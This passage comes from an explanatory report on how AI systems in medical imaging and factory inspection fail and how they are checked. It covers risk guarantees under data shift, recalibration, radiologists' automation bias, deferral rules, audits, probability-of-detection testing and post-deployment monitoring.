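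| Share of the image marked, one threshold | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| Share of the image marked, two thresholds | 11.4% | 20.0% |

The breast result is slightly over the limit, which can happen because the guarantee applies only to the average. When the researchers divided the calibration and test images in 500 other ways, the average for distant errors was about 19% on both datasets, but the result exceeded 20% in 41% of the divisions for skin and 43% for breast. The breast images also lack patient identifiers, so several may come from the same patient, while the proof assumes that the images are independent.

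Protecting individual images requires marking much more of each image. To keep the share of images that exceed the limit to about 5% in each region, the software had to mark 23.7% of the average skin image and 38.6% of the average breast image.

Separate limits also depend on the quality of the underlying score. In one breast image, the segmentation network missed a small lesion entirely and the error-marking network responded only weakly, so much of the lesion stayed unmarked. Neither threshold could mark the rest of the lesion without also marking a large part of the image.

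Developers can set separate limits only for groups they can identify in advance and have enough examples of. A hospital could do this for two scanner models, but not for a rare subtype of disease that nobody has noticed. No method can guarantee such a limit for each individual image without further assumptions.

### What happens to guarantees when images change

All these guarantees assume that new cases behave as if drawn at random from the same source as the calibration cases. A factory can break this assumption even when its parts look the same. For example, 3,000 parts checked from one afternoon may share the same tool wear, lighting and batch of metal, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 parts spread over a year.

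Adhikary and colleagues tested a guarantee on scans from a different source. They chose thresholds for each organ on 236 CT scans from a public collection called AMOS, with a limit of 10% missed tissue. To check the method on data from the same source, they split these scans at random 20 times, each time choosing thresholds on 150 and testing them on the other 86. Every organ stayed within the limit in at least 95% of the splits, above the guaranteed 90%. They then applied the thresholds from all 236 scans to 163 scans from RAOS, a collection of scans from cancer patients, many of whom had had organs partly or completely removed.

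Seven of the 12 organs exceeded the limit. The missed share rose from 6.3% to 29.7% for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and from 6.4% to 14.3% for the right kidney. The liver, stomach and bladder stayed within the limit with useful thresholds. Both adrenal glands did so only because their thresholds were zero, which marks the entire scan as adrenal gland. Surgery doesn't seem to explain the failures, since the average missed share was 11.1% in patients who had no organ removed and 12.2% in those who had one completely removed.

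The guarantee appeared to hold better with a smaller calibration set. With 59 AMOS scans instead of 236, typically only two organs exceeded the limit. Less data requires a wider safety margin, so the thresholds were lower and the software marked more tissue, including more healthy tissue. A guarantee may therefore hold at another hospital only because the outlines are too large to be useful.

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) reports that guarantees also failed for software that outlines blood vessels in the retina, across three public image collections from different cameras and populations. The software keeps producing outlines after such a failure, and the calibration calculation does not show that the limit no longer holds.

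A change in prevalence affects some guarantees and not others. In the earlier screening example, a guarantee that at most 0.1% of "all clear" results were wrong would have held in the screening programme but failed at the clinic, where 2.6% were wrong. A limit on the miss rate would have held in both places, because the system missed the same share of diseased patients in each. In practice, the clinic's patients might also have more advanced disease, which could change the miss rate.

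#### Recalibrating on local cases

A hospital can restore a guarantee by choosing new thresholds on its own labelled cases, without retraining the network. Paul and colleagues tried this with 200 skin images from another collection. With the original thresholds, the software left 26.2% of distant errors unmarked. They then repeatedly chose new thresholds on 100 of the images and tested them on the other 100. On average, the software now left 19.3% of distant errors unmarked, and the marked share of the image rose from 13.9% to 16.2%.

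For the CT software, the number of local scans needed depended on the organ and the type of guarantee. Adhikary and colleagues counted a threshold as usable if it met the 10% limit and at least half of the marked voxels belonged to the organ. For the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys, the stricter method needed 25 local scans and conformal risk control needed 10 to 15. The stricter method needed about 40 for the pancreas and 80 for the oesophagus. The gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands had no usable threshold even with 100 scans. For these organs, the hospital would need a better network or manual outlines.

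These numbers are probably optimistic, because the calibration and test scans came from the same site. They also apply to a limit of 10%. A factory that wants to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1% would need at least 999 real defects for every new production line, and any later change to the camera, lighting or model could require another set. Guaranteeing a very low error rate before installation is therefore rarely practical, so the factory has to rely partly on random audits of accepted parts.

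## Do people catch the errors that the system passes to them?

Reviewers can make mistakes, although most of the calculations above assumed that they always find the right answer. An inspector may pass a cracked part that the system deferred, and a radiologist may trust a wrong result on the screen. Hospitals and factories divide the work between people and AI in four main ways, and each leaves different errors undetected.

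| Arrangement | What people look at | Errors that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| AI clears the easy cases | Only the cases it did not clear | Disease in a cleared case |
| AI acts as second reader | Every case once, then the disagreements | Disease that both readers miss, and correct AI flags that people dismiss |
| AI warns after a person has passed a case | Every case, then the warnings | Disease that triggers no warning, and correct warnings that people reject |
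| A learned rule chooses between AI and person | Only the cases the rule sends them | Confident AI errors, and people's errors on the deferred cases |

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where many programmes already have two people read each mammogram.

### A warning after the radiologist has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests.

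The AI system, from the company Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists still read every examination.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 warnings shown. According to Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, which made up 12% of the cancers found in the group. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

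The table compares the AI group with the 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use the AI software.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small difference in adjusted recall rates could be due to chance.

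The adjustment was necessary because the study did not assign examinations at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers therefore had to change their planned analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists involved.

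Several checks supported the higher detection rate. In one, the researchers looked for an effect where there should have been none and found a difference of only 0.8%. The recall result is less certain, because the adjustment changed the rate from clearly higher to slightly lower.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive. Detection of this form rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

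The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the other group (0.23 per 1,000). With the AI software, they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning. The difference in detection is unadjusted and based on 45 cancers, so chance or the radiologists' choice of cases could also explain it.

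### Cancers that the AI flagged and people dismissed

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google AI system in place of the second reader, using past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. Doctors found cancer in 723 of these women at that screening, at the next one, or in the three years between them.

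Pairs of readers, drawn from a group of 22, settled disagreements in a step called arbitration. At one centre, they also reviewed cases that both original readers wanted to recall. They could see the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration and the share still marked for recall afterwards.

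| When doctors found the cancer | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screening (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

With the AI, the readers flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers, but arbitration removed almost all of that advantage. The final result was about as good as with two human readers.

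The arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, and doctors found 80 of these only later. Some of the dismissals were reasonable. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. Among these 84, the AI had boxed the wrong place in 36 and only the cancer in 24. The rest had a mixture of right and wrong boxes, or a second cancer that the AI had not located. For many of the women, the arbitrators could also compare earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use.

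The arbitrators also dismissed AI flags for 2,307 women without cancer, so about one in 26 of the flags they dismissed was for a woman with cancer. About 250 cancers never reached arbitration because neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged them.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, but their counts imply a reduction closer to a third. The AI could not assess 8.7% of the women, such as those with implants, so these women would still need two human readers.

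A fixed rule could replace arbitration, but it would have to trade more misses for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated two such rules for chest radiographs read by an AI and an emergency physician. Flagging a finding if either reported it gave a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 90.0%. Requiring both to report it gave 45.0% and 99.5%.

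### Mammograms that nobody reads

Reading workload falls most when the AI clears cases without any human reading. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", the number of readings would have fallen by 57%, and detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the other group. This calculation includes only the cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed.

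*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) included some of those missed cancers. The researchers used 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, with 864 cancers diagnosed within a year. The AI model Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers simulated clearing every mammogram that scored at or below a threshold. They divided the cancers in the cleared mammograms into those that radiologists had caught and those that radiologists had also missed.

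| Threshold | Mammograms cleared | Cancers cleared | Cleared cancers that radiologists had caught | Missed cancers among mammograms still read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 147 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 129 |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 66 |

At a threshold of 0.20, nobody would look at the mammograms of 223 women with cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of these cancers, so using this threshold would add 141 misses. It would also spare 5,803 healthy women a recall.

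Radiologists with fewer mammograms to read might find some of the cancers they used to miss. At 0.05, they would have to find 30 (23%) of the 129 missed cancers to make up for the losses. Bernstein and colleagues assume 30% for illustration, which would mean no overall increase in missed cancers, but nobody has measured the true figure. At 0.20, they could not make up for the losses even if they found all 66.

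The 0.20 threshold comes from a common formula, Youden's J, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The sample contained 131 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so the formula treats one missed cancer as equal to 131 unnecessary readings. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a hospital that considers a missed cancer worse than 131 unnecessary readings should choose a lower threshold.

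The danger also depends on the AI system. Among mammograms that Mirai would clear at 0.20, radiologists had caught 1.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 0.17 per 1,000 among those that Vara's system tagged as normal. The comparison is rough, partly because some of the German radiologists could see Vara's tags and may have looked less carefully.

### A rule that chooses between AI and doctor

A hospital can use past cases to learn when its doctors are more reliable than its AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system called CoDoC for this purpose. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how often the doctor and the AI are right at each score, and it defers to the doctor at the scores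 where the doctor does better.

If the AI's answer is "healthy", deferral changes the result only when the doctor reports disease. At a score z, deferral is therefore worthwhile if

λ × P(z and doctor reports disease | diseased) > (1 − λ) × P(z and doctor reports disease | healthy).

Here λ is the weight on sensitivity, and 1 − λ is the weight on specificity. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a range of scores just below the AI's cut-off contains 10% of diseased patients and 2% of healthy ones. Doctors report disease in 60% of these diseased patients and 10% of these healthy ones. The left side is 0.03 and the right side 0.001, so the system defers.

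Suppose the lowest range of scores contains 2% of diseased patients and 60% of healthy ones, and doctors report disease in 40% of the diseased patients in this range and 5% of the healthy ones. The left side is 0.004 and the right side is 0.015, so the system accepts the AI's answer. It misses all the diseased patients in this range, including the 40% whom doctors would have caught.

In a simulation on British mammograms, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for double reading with arbitration. Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. On chest radiographs from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and even a very flexible rule fitted to the test answers barely improved on them. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing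 deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) used a similar approach for liver scarring and reduced radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned rules on 324 chest radiographs with real radiologists' readings. A rule that chose between the AI and a radiologist was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's result, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to people.

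That gain is little evidence that the rules catch individual errors. The best rule did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as "fracture". It had learned whom to trust for each finding, but it could not identify a particular radiograph that the AI had misread. Sun and colleagues also had to combine several radiologists' readings into one, because different radiologists had read different images.

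### What happens when the AI is wrong?

CoDoC's simulations used opinions that doctors had formed without AI. In many hospitals, doctors see the AI's answer and may change their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence.

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it with 27 radiologists, who assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

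| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A system can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases.

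The readers resisted false alarms better. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers therefore want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers. They warn against simply adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

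Reading the image before seeing the AI's result may not protect radiologists much from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane's team secretly changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. Six radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9% when they saw it after an initial reading. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless advises doctors to form their own reading before opening the AI's result.

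Experience helps people resist AI errors in some studies but not in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without false AI findings, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), wrong AI advice led examiners to wrongly change their decisions in 16.4% of cases, with no significant difference between experts and others.

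Some doctors rely too little on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists kept their correct diagnosis in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time, so reviewers like these would gain little from a good system.

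These experiments show that wrong AI advice can mislead people, but they don't show how often this happens in practice, because they contain far more AI errors than doctors would normally meet. The benefit of correct advice can also outweigh the harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI.

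### Does it help to show uncertainty?

After the 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each AI output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. There is little evidence that this helps people catch errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines on MRI scans with and without uncertainty displayed. The display raised their trust in the AI from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. These results don't show that the physicians caught more errors, and faster review with more trust could mean that they caught fewer.

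AI advice can also make people's confidence a less reliable sign of whether they are right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026), dentists and students looked for early tooth decay. With AI, they became more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, so a clinic that sent the cases they were least confident about to a specialist would catch fewer errors.

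Heat maps have had better results. Pesapane's team found that when the advice came first, radiologists followed 36.1% of wrong recommendations without heat maps and 17.8% with them. But every radiologist used the heat maps in the last of three sessions, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to groups. In a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory, workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and one group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. The heat map raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 7.7 percentage points. In a similar experiment, heat maps raised radiologists' balanced accuracy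 on chest radiographs by 4.7 points.

These results are consistent with the chest X-ray study in which heat maps added almost nothing to automatic error detection. A map can direct a person to a small area worth checking, even if it doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. However, the Siemens experiment can't show how well workers catch defects that the AI misses, because the AI missed only two of the 28.

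### Rare defects and the reviewer's workload

The Siemens boards had a defect rate of 14%, far higher than on most production lines. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an early experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

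Deferral can help, because the deferred cases usually contain a higher share of defects than the whole production line. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 1% are defective, and its system defers 10% of all parts to an inspector. Assume that:

- without deferral, the system would miss 20 of the 100 defects;
- the 1,000 deferred parts include 15 of those 20;
- they also include 25 defects that the system had classified correctly but with low confidence.

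The inspector then sees 40 defective parts in 1,000, or 4%. The table shows how the result depends on the inspector's own miss rate.

| Inspector's miss rate | System misses corrected, of 20 | Parts checked per corrected miss | Defects that escape, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 67 | 5 |
| 7% | 14 | 72 | 8 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 95 | 17 |

At the pace of the Siemens experiment, about ten seconds per image, an inspector with a 30% miss rate would take roughly 17 minutes to correct one of the system's misses. Checking parts at random would be much slower, since only one part in 500 has a defect that the system would miss. If the deferred parts also included 60 good ones that the system would have rejected, a perfect inspector would correct one system error of either kind for every 13 parts checked.

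The last column shows that deferral can introduce new errors. Without deferral, 20 defects would escape. With deferral to an inspector who misses 30% of defects, 17 still escape, because the inspector passes seven or eight of the 25 defects that the system had classified correctly. If the inspector missed more than 37.5%, more defects would escape than with the system alone. The factory can reduce this risk by showing inspectors the system's answer, or by requiring a second opinion before anyone passes a part that the system classified as defective.

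*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested another remedy, planting known targets among the ordinary cases. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, with a target in 10% of the displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and pointed it out after each answer. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

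A factory could likewise add parts with known defects to the inspector's queue. The students' results suggest that the planted defects must closely resemble the real ones. When the students looked for two different letters, how much planting helped them find each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planting scratched parts might therefore do little to help an inspector notice a hairline crack.

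## How is reliability checked after installation?

A person looks at every deferred case, but usually nobody looks at the accepted ones, so an undetected error leaves no record until a part breaks or a patient returns with symptoms. To learn how many errors a system lets through, a factory or hospital has to check many cases that look unremarkable. If 1 in 1,000 accepted cases is wrong, a random audit of 500 finds no errors about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

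### Random and targeted audits

A random audit gives every accepted case the same chance of a second check, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of selective risk. Audits reveal large failures faster than small ones. Suppose a factory rechecks 20 accepted parts a day. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes 50 days on average to find the first error. If a broken lamp raises the rate to 1 in 20, the factory has a 64% chance of finding an error on the first day.

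A targeted audit concentrates on cases the system is more likely to have judged wrongly, such as those with scores just above the threshold. Suppose a system has accepted 100,000 parts, 100 of them defective, and 40 of those are among the 5,000 parts with the lowest accepted scores. An audit of those 5,000 parts would include 40 defective ones, while a random sample of the same size would include about 5 on average.

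| | Lowest-scoring 5,000 | Other 95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | 40 | 60 |
| Errors expected in an audit of 500 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the audit finds none | 2% | 73% |

An audit of 500 low-scoring parts finds eight times as many errors as a random audit of the same size, and developers can use these errors to improve the model. But the audit misses the 60 errors made with the highest confidence, and it doesn't give the overall error rate.

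The factory can audit a sample of the low-scoring parts and a sample of the rest, then scale up the results to estimate the errors in each group. Four errors among 500 low-scoring parts suggest about 40 in that group. If 500 of the other parts contain no errors, the best estimate for that group is zero, but the binomial upper bound is about 570. Most of the uncertainty is about the confident predictions, so most of the checks should be on those parts.

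An auditor who overlooks 30% of defects will understate the miss rate by 30%. Repeating the same test can also repeat the same mistake, as it did when reviewers accepted the first inspector's reading of the Denver fan blade. A different test, such as cutting a few parts open, avoids this.

### The smallest flaw that a system reliably finds

A factory can also test its system on parts with known flaws. This is standard in non-destructive testing, which looks for hidden flaws without damaging the part. Inspectors examine specimens with flaws of many sizes, record each flaw as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve for the probability of detection (POD). A common form is

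POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ ln a)))

Here a is the flaw size, and β₀ and β₁ come from the data. If β₀ is 0, β₁ is 4 and a is in millimetres, the system finds 6% of 0.5-millimetre cracks, 50% of 1-millimetre cracks and 94% of 2-millimetre cracks.

*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) defines two summary figures. The first, a90, is the flaw size at which the estimated probability of detection reaches 90%, here about 1.7 millimetres. The second, a90/95, is the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. With few specimens, it might be 2.2 millimetres. The factory could then state with 95% confidence that the system finds at least 90% of 2.2-millimetre cracks.

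A simpler test uses flaws of one size. If a system detected only 90% of them, its chance of finding 29 out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. This is below 5%, so finding all 29 shows with 95% confidence that the system detects at least 90% of such flaws. With 28 flaws the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high. A test that allows one miss needs 46 flaws.

Even good systems often fail this test. One that finds 98% of flaws has only a 56% chance of finding all 29. Passing also doesn't establish the low miss rates many factories want, since a system that misses one flaw in ten can still pass occasionally.

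### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Specimens with realistic flaws are expensive, and a new alloy often requires a new set. Xia and colleagues therefore simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks of varying depth, width, angle and position. Five inspectors each read the images twice, which gave 1,050 hits and misses. The results varied more from crack to crack than from inspector to inspector, so a test with many readings of only a few cracks would have been much less informative than the number of readings suggests.

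A tight crack that is easy to see can become invisible if its angle to the X-ray beam changes by a few degrees. A detection curve therefore depends on which cracks the testers choose. Xia and colleagues simulated only open cracks that reach the surface, so their results may be too optimistic for cracks that are pressed shut. However, a simulation can use a detailed 3D scan of a real crack, whose rough surface is hard to reproduce in a test specimen.

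A neural network trained and tested on flaws from the same simulator may do well on the test by recognising traces of the simulation, which doesn't help it find real flaws.

### Qualifying a learned inspector

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) gives guidance for nuclear power plants, but its principles also apply to manufacturing. ENIQ is the European Network for Inspection and Qualification. It recommends that:

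- developers freeze the model before qualification. A second copy may keep learning, but inspectors can't use its results until it has passed its own qualification;
- the model takes a blind trial on data that played no part in its development;
- the trial includes especially difficult flaws, such as types that were rare in the training data;
- the trial may also include flaws smaller than the required size, to measure the safety margin.

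The body that runs the trial can require the model to find every flaw of the required size or larger. ENIQ considers qualification necessary even if the model only double-checks a human inspector's work, because the model's results may influence the inspector.

The guidance is still current, and the May 2026 edition of ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* added it to its list of recommended practices. Other industrial guidance is narrower. A guide to assisted defect recognition from the American standards organisation ASTM (2021) covers only software whose code and settings stay fixed after qualification. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance note for the use of machine learning and AI in NDE*, which covers ships and offshore structures, leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified staff.

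ENIQ expects a frozen model to perform as well in real inspections as it did in the trial. This is reasonable only if the images stay the same, so ENIQ advises inspectors to watch the false alarm rate. Sound metal is far more common than flaws, so a model that receives unfamiliar images will probably raise more false alarms before anyone notices a miss.

But a fall in false alarms can be just as serious as a rise, so monitoring needs a lower limit on the false-alarm rate as well as an upper one. In the earlier example, a lighting change lowered every anomaly score, which almost ended the false alarms but doubled the share of hairline cracks passed.

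A factory can also run a few known defective parts through the line on every shift. If detection of such parts has dropped from 99% to 80%, there is a 67% chance that the system will miss at least one of five different parts. Reusing the same five parts adds little information about the model but does show whether the camera and lights still work.

### How hospitals learn the truth

A hospital can't plant tumours in its patients, so it has to wait for other evidence.

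| Source | Typical delay | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's final report | Hours or days | Disease that both the radiologist and the AI missed |
| Biopsy or further scan | Days or weeks | Disease in people whom nobody referred |
| Cancer found between screenings or at the next one | Up to about three years | Disease in people who move away or whose records are incomplete |

Relying on biopsies alone can make a system look perfect. In the earlier screening example, the system caught 450 of 500 people with the disease. If only the people it flagged had further tests, the hospital's records would show 450 confirmed cases and no misses.

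*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much long follow-up matters. The researchers ran Google's mammography AI on past images of 115,973 British women and counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
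| At that screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A screening service that counted only the first group would conclude that the AI misses 9% of cancers. With full follow-up, the figure is 46%. Not all of these misses are errors, since some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening, and the first human reader flagged only 43.7% of all the cancers. The follow-up data also needed correcting because local databases can lack cancers found between screenings, so the researchers added known cases to match each service's reported rate.

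Delay also lets errors accumulate. If a fault on a production line lets ten extra defective parts through inspection each day and the first customer complaint arrives after six months, about 1,800 of those parts have already left the factory.

### A live test in British breast screening

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI at 12 screening sites in London. In this silent test, the AI processed new mammograms but its results didn't affect anyone's care. The researchers had used older images to set a separate threshold for each of the two screening services that run the sites. After about two weeks, they found that the AI was flagging far too many women for recall, so they chose new thresholds.

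| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI's AUROC for telling breasts with cancer from those without was 0.98, the same as on the older images. It still ranked the images well, but the fixed threshold had failed, much as in the three-site chest X-ray study.

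Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to changes between the tuning images, which date from around 2016, and the live test. The sites had since introduced newer mammography machines. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer model, the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers' specificity had also risen, and the mix of cases had changed.

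The team could correct the threshold so soon because recall rates are available immediately. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of patients. Screening detected cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women in the whole live test. At that rate, each group would need roughly 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

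The shift was also easier to notice because it raised the recall rate. If the new machines had instead made cancers look fainter, the recall rate might have fallen only slightly, and the missed cancers would have emerged over the next three years. A silent test before installation is therefore useful for setting the threshold, but a few weeks is too short to establish the miss rate.

### Comparing AI results with radiologists' reports

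Final reports arrive much sooner than follow-up, but someone has to read them. Stanford HAI notes that most monitoring of radiology AI still relies on labour-intensive reviews of small, hand-labelled samples. Language models can now do much of this reading.

In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American radiology practices. A commercial AI system from Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of the scans for bleeding inside the skull. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to extract the findings from the radiologists' reports so they could compare them with Aidoc's results.

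Radiologists reviewed 200 randomly selected cases to check the language model, GPT-4 Turbo. It was right every time it identified bleeding and 98.8% of the time when it identified none. The monitoring also showed that the odds of a false alarm from Aidoc were about seven times as high on Philips scanners and nearly four times as high in images with artefacts, a pattern that a single hospital might have missed.

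Even with a perfect score on 200 cases, the error rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, or about 5,000 of the 332,809 scans. A bigger problem is that the radiologists who wrote the reports had seen Aidoc's results. With the AI's help, they detected 93.6% of bleeds. If a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the AI also missed, the report matches the AI's result, and the comparison counts the error as a success. To find such cases, a hospital needs a fresh reading of some scans on which neither found a bleed.

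Hospitals can build this kind of monitor themselves. In *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues describe a monitor that tracked a brain CT product for nine months across 18 hospitals and about 16,000 scans. Five small open language models read each report, and the software accepted an interpretation if at least three agreed. The vote was necessary because agreement between individual models varied widely, with a kappa of 0.14 to 0.78, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The team removed the weakest models and still had people check a sample of the reports.

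### Drift alarms

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the images, the patients or the way people use a system. A drift alarm tracks quantities that can be measured without labels, such as image brightness, average confidence, or the share of cases flagged or deferred, and alerts someone when one of them leaves its normal range.

Suppose a system inspects 10,000 parts a day and normally flags 100 of them. If the parts are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so an engineer might set an alarm for fewer than 70 or more than 130 flags. Chance alone would trigger it about once a year. If the engineer tracks 20 unrelated quantities in the same way, there will be a false alarm about every 18 days.

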